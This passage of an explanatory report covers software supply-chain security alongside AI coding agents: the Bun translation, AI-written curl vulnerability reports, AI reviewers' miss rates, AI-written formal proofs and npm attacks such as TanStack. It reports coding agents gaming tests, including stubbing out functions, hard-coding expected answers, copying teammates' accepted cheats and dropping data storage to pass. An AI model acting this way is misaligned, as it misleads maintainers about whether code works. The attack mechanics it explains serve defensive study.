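or about 33 working weeks. The change that Sumner merged was larger still, adding 1,009,272 lines, which would take about 2,520 hours. Finishing within the 11 days would have needed 29 people reading eight hours a day. At its fastest, Claude wrote 1,300 lines a minute, nearly 200 times the assumed reading speed. The 400 lines are a guess, but no plausible figure closes a gap of that size.

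The project relied mainly on tests, rather than reading, to check the code. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so the same ones could run against the old and new versions. On one Linux system they made about 1.39 million checks, and Sumner confirmed that none had been skipped or deleted. Two further copies of Claude also reviewed each change. They didn't see the author's reasoning and were told to assume the change was wrong. Sumner also read a lot of the code, comparing the two versions side by side.

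When Sumner asked for code that compiled, some agents replaced the troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner then told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it.

Even so, 19 known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did) got through, and the team has since fixed them all. In one, a line of code both checked a condition and updated a list. Zig runs such a line in every build, but Rust leaves its version out of the release build, so the program worked in developers' test builds but not once it was released. The Zig and Rust lines looked almost identical, which probably made the mistake easy to overlook.

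This method works unusually well for translation because the old program defines the right answers. A new feature has no such reference. If one agent writes both the feature and its tests, the same misunderstanding can end up in both. Tests are also weak against sabotage. A backdoor that opens only for one secret input would pass all 1.39 million checks unless one of them used that input. Machine-checked proof can cover every input, but somebody must first state exactly what the program should do.

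### Bug reports at curl

Maintainers also have to read reports of security flaws. During 2025, curl received more and more reports that AI had made up, describing functions that didn't exist and crashes that had never happened. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, tried several remedies. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Anyone he banned could open another account. Public shaming helped, but not enough. On 1 February 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reports.

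The invented reports then largely disappeared, but the work of reviewing reports remained. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) dates the change to March, when reports became more numerous and their content improved. By October, according to Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026), they were typically accurate, and all of the hundreds received in the previous few months had involved AI to some extent. Advice to ignore them is bad because some describe real vulnerabilities.

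An accurate report takes longer to handle than an obvious fake. Stenberg's slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), estimate that each one takes hours to days. In late October about ten arrived each day, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October 2026. Even at three hours each, that is 30 hours of work a day, or nearly four people working full time.

Since 26 October, the curl project has asked people to post reports of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess them, as Stenberg announced in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026). More serious reports stay private. This gives attackers earlier notice of minor flaws, but over 90% of submissions in recent years were below "high" severity, and the main maintainers were close to exhaustion.

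The pressure hasn't eased since. In his weekly email of 5 December 2026, Stenberg mentions 25 more findings from a single AI scanner, which the team has put off until after the release due on 9 December. The team plans to publish 19 vulnerabilities alongside that release. People still review and approve every contribution, with help from AI reviewers. Stenberg also writes that curl will merge code from more authors in 2026 than in any previous year, and he thinks AI has given many of them the help and confidence to take part.

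### How well AI reviewers do

If people can't read all the code, the obvious remedy is to have AI read it. Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues (2026), in *Rising From the Ashes*, argue that agents apply the same scrutiny to every case without getting tired. They also suggest that agents could check each new contributor's changes for suspicious behaviour, which few volunteers have time to do. The paper doesn't measure how well this works, but other research gives some idea of how often AI reviewers miss flaws or raise false alarms.

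In one experiment in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), an AI reviewer approved only one of the 172 cheats it saw by coding agents. Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Vaid told them not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to report the problem if they couldn't complete the task properly. Some cheated anyway, for example by recognising the test's input and returning the wrong answer it expected.

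That is a miss rate of 0.6%, but these cheats were fairly crude. An attacker would work much harder to make a backdoor look like ordinary code, so the miss rate for real attacks could be far higher.

For false alarms, the best case is again curl. In November 2026 Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that searches open-source projects for security flaws, reported 45 vulnerabilities there. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes what the maintainers made of them:

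| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 reports, 41 identified a real problem, but 40 of them were false alarms as security warnings, partly because curl had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. The completely wrong report recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. A project that let an agent apply such advice automatically would have become less secure.

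False alarms are especially harmful when attacks are rare. Suppose one change in 10,000 is malicious, and an AI reviewer flags 99% of malicious changes and 2% of legitimate ones. The reviewer will flag about 200 legitimate changes for every attack it catches, and a busy maintainer may well start dismissing its warnings.

AI review can also add to the work it is meant to reduce. After projects adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests and 14% more comments on each, according to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026). Bots also submitted more and larger pull requests.

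### Why a second AI reviewer may add little

A second reviewer looks like a cheap way to catch what the first one missed. If each misses 10% of flaws, and their misses are independent, together they miss only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. The general rule is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

Two copies of one model are likely to miss the same flaws, so the chance that the second misses a flaw the first missed could be much higher than 10%. At 50%, the pair misses 5% of flaws, and at 100%, the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed.

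Adding more copies of a model as reviewers won't catch the flaws that the model can't recognise. Suppose it can't recognise 5% of flaws, and each copy misses 5% of the rest at random. One copy misses about 10% of flaws, two together miss 5.2%, and ten together still miss about 5%. Hiding the author's reasoning from the reviewers, as Sumner did, stops a bad argument from persuading them, but it can't remove a blind spot that they share with the author.

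Models from different companies should share fewer blind spots, but they can still miss the same things. On 24 August 2026 Stenberg reported that tools from Anthropic and OpenAI could find nothing more in curl. Within days Aisle's system produced 29 reports, which led to six published vulnerabilities, according to *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026). Aisle published this account to promote its own product, but the six vulnerabilities are real. The two clean results were therefore weaker evidence of curl's security than they seemed. The case doesn't prove that the first two tools made correlated errors, since two tools that each miss a lot could both find nothing even if their errors were unrelated.

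All of these calculations assume that flaws occur by chance, but an attacker with access to the reviewing model can test different versions of a backdoor in private and submit only one that passes. If each version has an independent 10% chance of passing, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^22 ≈ 0.90). Attackers can't run these private tests on a human maintainer, which is a good reason to keep one involved.

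### Agents that copy each other's cheating

Agents' errors can also become correlated because agents copy each other. In Vaid's experiments, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Others worked in teams and could open a shared file of their teammates' code, which showed whether an automatic check had accepted each piece. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

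In the experiment with the AI reviewer, 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, even though nearly all of them saw it labelled as rejected. The reviewer was the same model as these agents, and it recognised the cheat almost every time. A model's skill at reviewing code is therefore a poor guide to how it behaves when writing code.

Warnings worked best when the cheat had not yet been approved. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled, but 82% did if it was labelled "accepted". Cheating also carried over to a new problem in the same conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat did it again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. Most of that difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

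These results may not hold for every model. About four-fifths of the 20,111 agents ran on one OpenAI model, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted. Every task contained a test that agents could pass only by cheating, so they were more tempted to cheat than they would be in most programming work. Vaid also didn't test whether reviewers become more lenient after seeing bad work accepted.

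Agents working on a software project can all see the code that has already been accepted, so a shortcut that gets past review may become an example for the next agent. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. Starting a fresh agent for each task is another easy precaution. Keeping rejected changes out of agents' view would also be sensible, though nobody has yet shown how much this helps.

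### Rationing attention by what a change can touch

When a project receives more changes than people can review, He and colleagues advise deciding in advance which ones may skip human review, because otherwise the choice depends on who happens to be busy. Size is a bad criterion, since one altered line in the script that publishes the date package can do more harm than a thousand lines of translated month names.

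A better question is what the change could affect if it were malicious. Jha and colleagues rank coding agents by their reach, from a single line of code to systems that many people share, and a project can rank changes similarly.

| What the change can touch | Human reading | Other checks |
|---|---|---|
| Build, installation and publishing scripts, stored passwords, review rules, instructions for agents, and files a person can't read | Two people read every line | Never merge automatically |
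| Logins, encryption, input from strangers, access to files or the network, and new dependencies | One person reads every line and can explain it without AI | Hidden tests, and review by a different model from the one that wrote it |
| Ordinary calculations with none of this access | A random sample | Tests and AI review |
| Spelling and layout | A small random sample | Automatic checks |

Unreadable files belong in the top row because the xz attacker hid malicious code in what looked like test data. Instructions for agents also belong there because an agent may obey them. Changes to documentation that agents read need similar care, even if they look like spelling corrections.

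An ordinary program should sort the changes by the files they alter and the functions they call, because a contributor's description may be false and a clever comment may mislead an AI. The program will still make mistakes. JavaScript packages can normally read files and open network connections, so code that appears only to do a harmless calculation may do these things too. When the correct row is uncertain, the program should put the change in the higher one.

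Suppose 20,000 changed lines arrive each week and the maintainers have a combined eight hours to review them. At 400 lines an hour, they can read 3,200 lines. If 500 lines fall in the top row and 1,500 in the second, reading the first group twice and the second once uses 2,500 lines of that capacity. The maintainers can then read 700 of the other 18,000 lines, or about 4%.

That sample is useful for finding bad habits. If a fraction *f* of changes has a problem that a careful reader would spot, the chance of finding at least one in *n* randomly chosen changes is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. When 10% are bad, 22 checks give a 90% chance. Bodkin and colleagues use the same figure for their proposed audits, in which developers must explain selected work without AI help. But if only one change in 10,000 is malicious, a 90% chance requires about 23,000 checks. Fully reading the changes in the top two rows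 therefore matters much more than the sample for catching a rare attack.

If the work in those two rows alone takes more time than the maintainers have, the project should accept fewer changes. In October 2026 curl began limiting each contributor to two open pull requests, whether or not they use AI.

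## Proving that code meets its specification

Reviews and tests can both miss a backdoor that opens for only one secret input, but a mathematical proof about a program can cover every possible input. Writing such proofs and having a computer check them is called formal verification. The specification states precisely what the code must do, and the proof shows in logical steps that the code does it. A small program called the checker examines each step and accepts or rejects the proof. The result doesn't depend on whether the proof came from an expert, an anonymous account or an AI agent.

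### A sorting function

Suppose a stranger offers the date package a function that puts a list of dates in order. An obvious specification is that no date in the output comes before an earlier one:

for all positions *i* < *j*, output[*i*] ≤ output[*j*].

If a specification requires only that the output dates be in order, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has no dates in the wrong order. The specification must also require the output to contain the same dates as the input. If that means only that every date in one list appears somewhere in the other, the function could still turn two bookings on 3 May into one. The specification must therefore require each date to appear exactly as many times in the output as in the input.

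Suppose the stranger's function returns an empty list unchanged. Given a longer list, it sets the first date aside, sorts the rest in the same way, and inserts the first date just before the first one that isn't earlier than it, or at the end if there is none. The proof goes as follows:

1. An empty list is in order, and returning it unchanged loses nothing.
2. Assume that the function correctly sorts every list of *n* dates. Given *n* + 1 dates, it therefore sorts the last *n* correctly.
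3. Every date before the inserted one is earlier, and every date after it is the same or later, so the whole list is in order. Inserting adds one copy of one date and removes nothing, so the counts also match.
4. The function therefore works for lists of length 0, so also for length 1, then length 2, and so on for every length.

### Code that carries its own proof

In 1997 the computer scientist George Necula proposed sending a proof along with a program, so that the recipient could run the program safely without trusting its author. He called this proof-carrying code, and it works like this:

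1. The recipient publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that programs may use only the memory assigned to them.
2. The author compiles the program and constructs a proof that the result obeys the policy.
3. The author sends the compiled program and the proof together.
4. The recipient's computer uses the policy and the program it received to work out a logical formula. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.
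5. A checker tests whether the proof establishes that formula. If it does, the recipient can run the program.

The fourth step protects against tampering. If someone alters the program in transit, the recipient's computer works out the formula from the altered version, and the old proof will normally fail. If the proof still succeeds, the altered program obeys the policy too. Unlike a signature, this check gives evidence about what the file does.

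The author has to find the proof, which is the hard part, and the recipient only has to check it. The recipient can write one policy and apply it to thousands of programs. But a safety policy covers much less than full correctness. For example, a date package that misreads 29 February can still satisfy every memory-safety rule.

### The cost of seL4 and CompCert

For decades, few projects could spare the labor such proofs required. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs may do. Proving its 8,700 lines of code correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). That is about 435 lines of code per person-year, roughly what a careful reader might get through in an hour. At that rate, proving a program the size of Bun would take more than 1,200 person-years.

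CompCert is a compiler for the C language with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source code requires. The proof is eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). The effort was worthwhile. When researchers at the University of Utah tested C compilers with random programs in 2011, they found errors in every one, but CompCert's were in parts that the proof didn't cover.

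### Proofs written by AI

Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that language models are well suited to writing proofs because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the model can try again. A failed attempt wastes computing time but doesn't cause bad code to be accepted.

Leonardo de Moura, who created the programming language and proof checker Lean, thinks AI makes such proofs necessary as well as easy to produce. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), he argues that a specification is the defence against a model that somebody has tampered with, because it defines correct behaviour independently of the model. The specification can even be a slow program that is simple enough to be obviously right. An AI then writes a fast version and proves that the two always give the same result. The insertion method above could serve as the specification for a faster sorting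 function.

De Moura's main example is zlib, a very widely used compression library. His colleague Kim Morrison had Claude rewrite it in Lean with little human guidance. Claude proved that compressing data and then decompressing it always returns the original, provided the data is smaller than one gibibyte (about a billion bytes). The work took about a week and 32,000 lines of proof, according to AI Engineer (2026). De Moura says the size limit was added only to make the proof easier.

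That theorem would also hold for a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged. The evidence that Claude's version produces zlib's format is that it passed the original library's tests. Proofs and tests can therefore each check properties that the other misses.

By October 2026, AI was proving properties of software already in use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the company Theorem on 123 open-source libraries that already had fuzz tests, which feed a program large amounts of random input to see whether it crashes. Claude turned the tests into specifications and proved that the compiled programs would finish without crashing or misusing memory. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the guarantees cover only the tests' 239 entry points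 and inputs under 64 megabytes.

The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. That is about 33 lines of proof for each machine instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. The proofs rule out the kind of memory error that caused Heartbleed.

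Cryptography is another natural target because its specifications are already mathematical. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach translated deployed cryptographic code into Lean and had AI systems complete the proofs (*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, 2026). *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that in November Google DeepMind's agents wrote more than three million lines of Lean to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to the machine instructions.

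### When "verified" means very little

A program can pass a checker without a proof that it does its job. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a published system in which a language model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in automatic prover. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on a standard set of 164 simple programming tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition, which is a statement of what must be true of the result. Dafny had checked, for example, that these programs would eventually stop, but not that their answers were right.

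A postcondition can also be too weak. In one of the paper's examples, a function should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the result not be negative, so a function that always returns 0 meets it. Vempaty and colleagues' system requires each proof to refer to a separately written specification. Even so, 11% of its proved programs on one set of tasks and 15% on another failed hidden tests. On the harder set, only 535 of 6,870 attempts succeeded from start to finish. Opus 4.7 is no longer a leading model, and newer ones may well be better at finding proofs, but that wouldn't fix a bad specification.

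The danger is greatest when one agent writes both the code and its specification, because it can weaken the specification until the proof succeeds. Agents already do something similar with tests. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes an agent that made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data, and still passed every test. Someone other than the agent that wrote the code should therefore write the specification, or at least read it.

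### A proof that nobody had read

The best demonstration that a proof can be useful without being read comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, and it was 17 million lines of Lean. At 400 lines an hour, reading it would take 42,500 hours, or more than 20 years of full-time work.

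The Lean community certified the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as correct the next day. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the statement of the hypothesis came from Lean's main mathematics library, where experts had already vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same proof file. Two independent tools confirmed that the proved theorem was exactly the vetted statement, and several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one of these checkers took less than 28 minutes.

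A version of only 76,000 lines followed on 25 November, and it also passed computer checks. A person could read it in about five weeks. It will help mathematicians understand the argument, but it doesn't make the theorem any more certain.

People still had to read the statement, and errors in statements can be easy to miss. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number. The post also examines 290 papers that OpenAI published with Lean code. In about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

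Software specifications are usually harder to vet than the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians have studied for over 160 years. A new package's specification may be a week old, and its author may be the only person who has read it.

### What still has to be trusted

The proof checker can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. He made it with AI help, and it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the small part that checks every proof. The developers fixed the bug within an hour of receiving a report, according to their account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The independent checker nanoda didn't have that bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit Lean's bug and a different one in nanoda, according to the release notes from Lean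 (2026). Using two checkers protects well against accidents, but less well against an attacker who has studied both.

*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a stronger remedy, a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. The Lean community used it to check the Riemann proof. Breitner had not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

A bug outside the kernel can mislead people too. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that made Lean display a nonsensical proof as checked. Compiling a proof can also run code that its author put in it, so checking a stranger's proof carries some of the same risk as installing a stranger's package. The final checks on the Riemann proof avoided this risk by using an exported file that contained no code to run.

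A proof about source code also assumes that the compiler translates it correctly. A proof about the compiled program removes that assumption. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) reports such a proof for a complete program on x86, the processor family in most servers. Proofs of this kind still rely on a mathematical model of the processor and the operating system. Anthropic's proofs use a model of RISC-V, a different processor family, so they don't directly cover x86 programs.

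Verified code also usually runs alongside code that nobody has verified. *who watches the watchers* describes 105 million fuzz tests of Claude's version of zlib. The tests found no memory errors in the verified code but found one in the Lean software that runs it. In February, Symbolic Software (2026) published five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company known for formal verification. Cryspen replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Even if that is true, anyone who installed a whole affected library also installed the vulnerable code.

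Hardware can also behave in ways the proof's model leaves out. In 2018 researchers showed that many processors leak secrets while predicting which instructions will come next. A proof that a program computes the right results doesn't rule out such leaks.

For malicious code, the most important gap is behaviour that the specification doesn't mention. A sorting function could return a sorted list and also send a copy of it to a stranger. A proof that a program never crashes wouldn't exclude a backdoor like the one in xz, which was meant to run an attacker's commands. De Moura gives the example of encryption code whose running time varies slightly with the secret key, which can reveal the key to someone who measures the time. A proof can exclude all of these, but only if somebody thinks to forbid them in the specification.

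### Which software is worth proving

The main argument for expecting a big change is that agents can now do in days or weeks the proof work that once took experts years. Proving a library correct also benefits everyone who uses it. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* considers widely used programs of under 200,000 lines relatively safe choices for verification. Lorica argues that proofs could also speed up development, because an agent can try risky optimisations if a checker will reject any that change the results.

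The argument against this kind of proof is that most software has no specification worth proving it against. A village hall's booking page, for example, should be easy to use, but nobody can write that as a formula. The hall's committee will change its mind about cancellations after seeing the page, and the payment company will change its own system without consulting the committee. A complete specification of the page might be as long as its code, change just as often and contain as many mistakes.

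Each side is right about a different kind of code. The booking page will still be checked by running tests and having people try it out. But many of the packages it depends on do jobs with stable, written rules, such as compressing data, encrypting it or reading dates. These packages are also the most widely shared, so a successful attack on one does the most damage.

Even a package without a full specification could have a useful safety policy of the kind Necula proposed. For the date package, the policy might be that it reads the text it is given, returns a date, and never opens a file or a network connection. A package proven to follow this policy couldn't steal a password, though it could still get 29 February wrong. Running the package in a sandbox, which blocks forbidden actions as they happen, can enforce much the same rule without a proof. For most packages, a sandbox will probably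 remain the easier choice.

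## Protecting the build and the right to publish

In 2020, SolarWinds signed and sent out a backdoored update to Orion, its network-management program, and about 18,000 organisations received it. Intruders had put a program on the company's build machine that swapped one source file for a doctored copy when Orion was compiled, then put the original back, so SolarWinds' developers saw only the original. The security firm FireEye, itself a victim, discovered the backdoor that December, about nine months after the first bad update came out.

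Proving Orion's source code correct wouldn't have prevented this attack, because the build machine compiled different code. Checking the signature didn't help either, since it showed only that the update came from SolarWinds, which was true. After code passes review, a project still has to protect the machines that build it and the right to publish the result under the project's name.

### How one stolen credential leads to others

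The SolarWinds intruders tampered with one company's product. Shai-Hulud, the self-spreading program (or worm) that hit npm in September 2025, used each victim to reach the next:

1. The worm obtains a maintainer's npm publishing credential.
2. It publishes infected versions of that maintainer's packages.
3. Developers and build pipelines install them, and an installation script runs the worm.
4. The worm searches each machine for credentials. If it finds one that can publish to npm, it returns to step 2.

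Early reports counted about 40 infected packages. The total reached 195, with over 500 malicious versions, according to SecurityWeek's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks*.

Whether such a worm keeps spreading depends on how many new publishing credentials it gains, on average, from each one it already has. Call this number *R*:

*R* = *k* × *m* × *T* × *c*

Here *k* is the number of packages that one credential can publish, *m* is the number of machines that install each package per hour, and *T* is the number of hours the infected version stays available. The last factor, *c*, is the fraction of those machines that hold a usable credential the worm doesn't have yet.

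Suppose a typical credential opens four packages, 50 machines an hour install each one, npm removes the infected versions after two hours, and one machine in 200 has a new credential. Then *R* = 4 × 50 × 2 × 1/200 = 2. The number of newly stolen credentials doubles in each round and reaches 1,024 in the tenth. If npm removes the infected versions after half an hour instead, *R* falls to 0.5 and the worm dies out. When *R* is below 1, the expected total, including the first credential, is

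1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1/(1 − *R*),

which is two credentials in this case.

Because the factors multiply, several partial defences can together stop a worm that none of them would stop alone. Halving three of the four factors lowers *R* from 2 to 0.25. But *R* is an average, and a worm that is dying out can still do enormous damage if it reaches the maintainer of a very popular package.

Agents increase *m*. Bloom Security, which sells protection against this kind of attack, estimates that AI agents install close to 350 packages a month on a developer's machine, or about 12 a day, not counting dependencies (Zorz, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*). Golan Myers, a researcher at Bloom, says this could help a worm spread. An agent on a popular maintainer's computer could install a compromised package without being asked, and the attacker could then use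 that computer to publish malicious code to all of the maintainer's users.

Endor Labs, another security company, counted five waves of the Shai-Hulud family of malware in the eight months to May 2026.

### Signing without a permanent key

A traditional signing key is a secret that somebody has to protect for years, and anyone who copies it can sign malware. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source projects, uses keys that exist for only a few minutes. When a build pipeline on GitHub signs a package, the process goes like this:

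1. The pipeline generates a new pair of keys.
2. GitHub gives the pipeline an identity token, a short signed statement of which repository it belongs to and which workflow (a file of instructions) it is following.
3. The pipeline sends the token and the public key to Sigstore. After checking GitHub's signature on the token, Sigstore issues a certificate that links the key to that workflow. The certificate is valid for about ten minutes.
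4. The pipeline signs the package's hash and discards the private key.
5. Sigstore records the signature in a transparency log, a public record that nobody can secretly change.

The log entry shows that the pipeline signed while the certificate was valid, so people can still check the signature years later. The certificate names a repository instead of an unfamiliar key, which makes it easier to know who should have signed. But anyone who obtains the identity token can sign as the project.

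### Trusted publishing

The same kind of token can control who uploads a package. Many projects used to store an npm password or access token in their pipeline's settings, where it might stay valid for years. Shai-Hulud looked for these credentials. In 2023 PyPI introduced an alternative called trusted publishing, which it had developed with the security firm Trail of Bits (*Trusted publishing*, 2023). npm did the same in July 2025.

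1. A maintainer tells npm which repository may publish the package and which workflow file it will use.
2. When that workflow runs, GitHub issues it an identity token.
3. npm checks GitHub's signature and compares the token with the maintainer's settings.
4. If they match, npm gives the pipeline a publishing credential that expires within minutes.
5. The pipeline uploads the package.

With trusted publishing, a worm that searches a maintainer's laptop finds no stored publishing token, which lowers *c*. This only works if the maintainer also gets rid of the old tokens, because npm keeps accepting them until someone changes a separate setting. About half of 27 heavily downloaded npm packages did not use trusted publishing in May 2026, according to Commit's *Half of npm's Top Packages Don't Use Trusted Publishing*.

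In its documentation, npm describes the short-lived tokens as ones that "cannot be extracted or reused". In May 2026 an attacker extracted one.

### What provenance records

When a package comes from a public repository through trusted publishing on GitHub, npm also publishes a provenance attestation, a signed statement of which source and build system produced the file. It identifies the file by its hash and lists the build platform, repository, commit, branch, workflow and particular run.

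How much trust such a statement deserves depends on who could have interfered with it. The industry standard SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sorts builds into levels on this basis.

| Build level | What it promises | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The project supplies a record of how it built the file | Anyone who can replace the file may be able to replace the record too |
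| 2 | A hosted platform runs the build and signs the record | Malicious code inside one build may reach the signing identity or affect other builds |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from each other and keeps signing keys out of their reach | The platform may faithfully build bad source code or follow bad instructions |

npm's built-in provenance reaches level 2, according to SLSA (2026), the standard's own project. That is enough to expose an impostor who publishes a package under a confusingly similar name, because the impostor can't produce a record from the genuine repository. Even at level 3, users have to trust the platform. An intruder who controlled the build machine itself, as at SolarWinds, could still tamper with the result.

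### The TanStack compromise

TanStack makes open-source libraries for web applications, one of which has more than 12 million downloads a week. It was careful by the usual standards. All its maintainers used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, and it published through trusted publishing. But on 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in about six minutes, all with valid provenance.

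According to TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026), on 10 May the attacker copied the project's repository and prepared a malicious change under the name "claude", with a made-up address meant to suggest Anthropic's AI model. The next morning the attacker opened a pull request titled "WIP: simplify history build".

TanStack's main tests waited for a maintainer's approval because the pull request came from a newcomer. But a second job, which measured how each change would affect package size, used a trigger that skips this approval, so it built the newcomer's code immediately.

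Whoever wrote that job had seen the danger and given the job read-only permissions. Those permissions didn't cover the cache, a store of downloaded files that the project's automated jobs share to save time. The attacker's code left altered files there. Within 42 minutes of opening the pull request, the attacker had emptied and closed it, leaving little for anyone to notice.

Nothing more happened for nearly eight hours. At 19:15 UTC a maintainer accepted an unrelated fix from somebody else, which started the release pipeline, and the pipeline loaded the altered files from the cache. The tests failed, so the pipeline skipped its publishing step, but the attacker's code was already running on the same machine. It took the pipeline's identity token and used it to upload packages directly to npm. The same thing happened when a second accepted fix started another run.

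Installing a bad version ran a program that collected credentials for cloud services, GitHub and npm, then tried to infect other packages the victim maintained. The worm reached more than 170 packages, and its later victims included Grafana Labs, which published *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026).

An outside researcher reported the attack publicly. TanStack's summary puts the report within 20 minutes, but its timeline puts it at about 19:50, half an hour after the first uploads. The project had no alert of its own. The maintainers also couldn't withdraw most of the bad versions, because npm doesn't let maintainers remove a package that others depend on. They had to deprecate the versions and wait for npm's security team, which added hours.

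TanStack admits it was lucky that the malicious code broke the tests, which made the attack easy to notice. A more careful attacker might have gone undetected for hours longer.

### The boundary that failed

The size-measuring job was supposed to run strangers' code safely, and the release pipeline to run only code the project had accepted, but the shared cache connected them. TanStack's maintainers had never audited this kind of job, although its dangers were well known. In a 2025 note about Shai-Hulud for CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, Cullen had advised isolating builds so that untrusted code never has access to publishing credentials.

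The damage was widespread because one pipeline could publish many packages. Larson, of the Python Software Foundation, explains that this arrangement is common and that registries have to support it, since many projects keep several packages in one repository. The arrangement makes *k* large, even though an attacker doesn't have to steal a stored credential.

Each malicious package came with an attestation, and its statements were accurate:

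| Field | What the attestation stated | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Build platform | A machine hosted by GitHub | Yes |
| Repository | TanStack's router repository | Yes |
| Workflow | The project's normal release workflow | Yes |
| Branch | The main branch | Yes |

The attestation contained no evidence that TanStack had meant to publish these files, or that only the project's own code had run during the build. A user who checked every field against the expected value would have accepted the malware. The one obvious sign of trouble, outside the attestation, was that packages had come out of two pipeline runs that both ended in failure. SLSA points out that an alert for this would have revealed the attack within minutes, but standard verification tools don't check whether a run succeeded.

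SLSA disputes some reports that the packages had level 3 provenance, arguing that a real level 3 platform would have kept one build from altering the files that another build uses. That seems right for this attack, but SLSA has an interest in defending its own standard. It also concedes that isolating builds does not protect against bad instructions.

An attack on Red Hat three weeks later used bad instructions. On 1 June, somebody who had taken over a maintainer's account put a counterfeit release workflow on temporary branches of the company's repositories and used it to publish more than 30 infected packages. Boost Security's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* recounts that the packages had valid provenance, and that protection on the main branch didn't help because the attacker never touched that branch. npm's settings for a trusted publisher include the repository and the workflow's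 filename, but not the branch. A careful reading of the attestation should have helped here, because it would have shown an unfamiliar branch.

*Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a further campaign in September that involved another compromised package with valid provenance. Provenance is still worth having because it rules out a file uploaded from an attacker's laptop and gives investigators somewhere to start, but it is much weaker evidence of good intentions than a green tick on a package's page suggests.

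### The wrong owner of the right name

The TanStack and Red Hat attackers got inside a genuine repository. Bloom Security found that, for some packages, an attacker could instead take over the repository's old name.

GitHub lets people rename, move and delete repositories, and the old name may then become available to anyone. To avoid confusion, GitHub gives every repository a permanent number and includes it in its identity tokens. But until a package's first successful release through trusted publishing, npm compared only the repository's name.

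Suppose the maintainer of the date package sets up trusted publishing, keeps releasing by hand, and later renames the repository. A stranger could then create a repository with the old name, add a workflow file with the expected filename, and publish the date package without stealing anything. npm would attach a valid attestation naming the stranger's repository.

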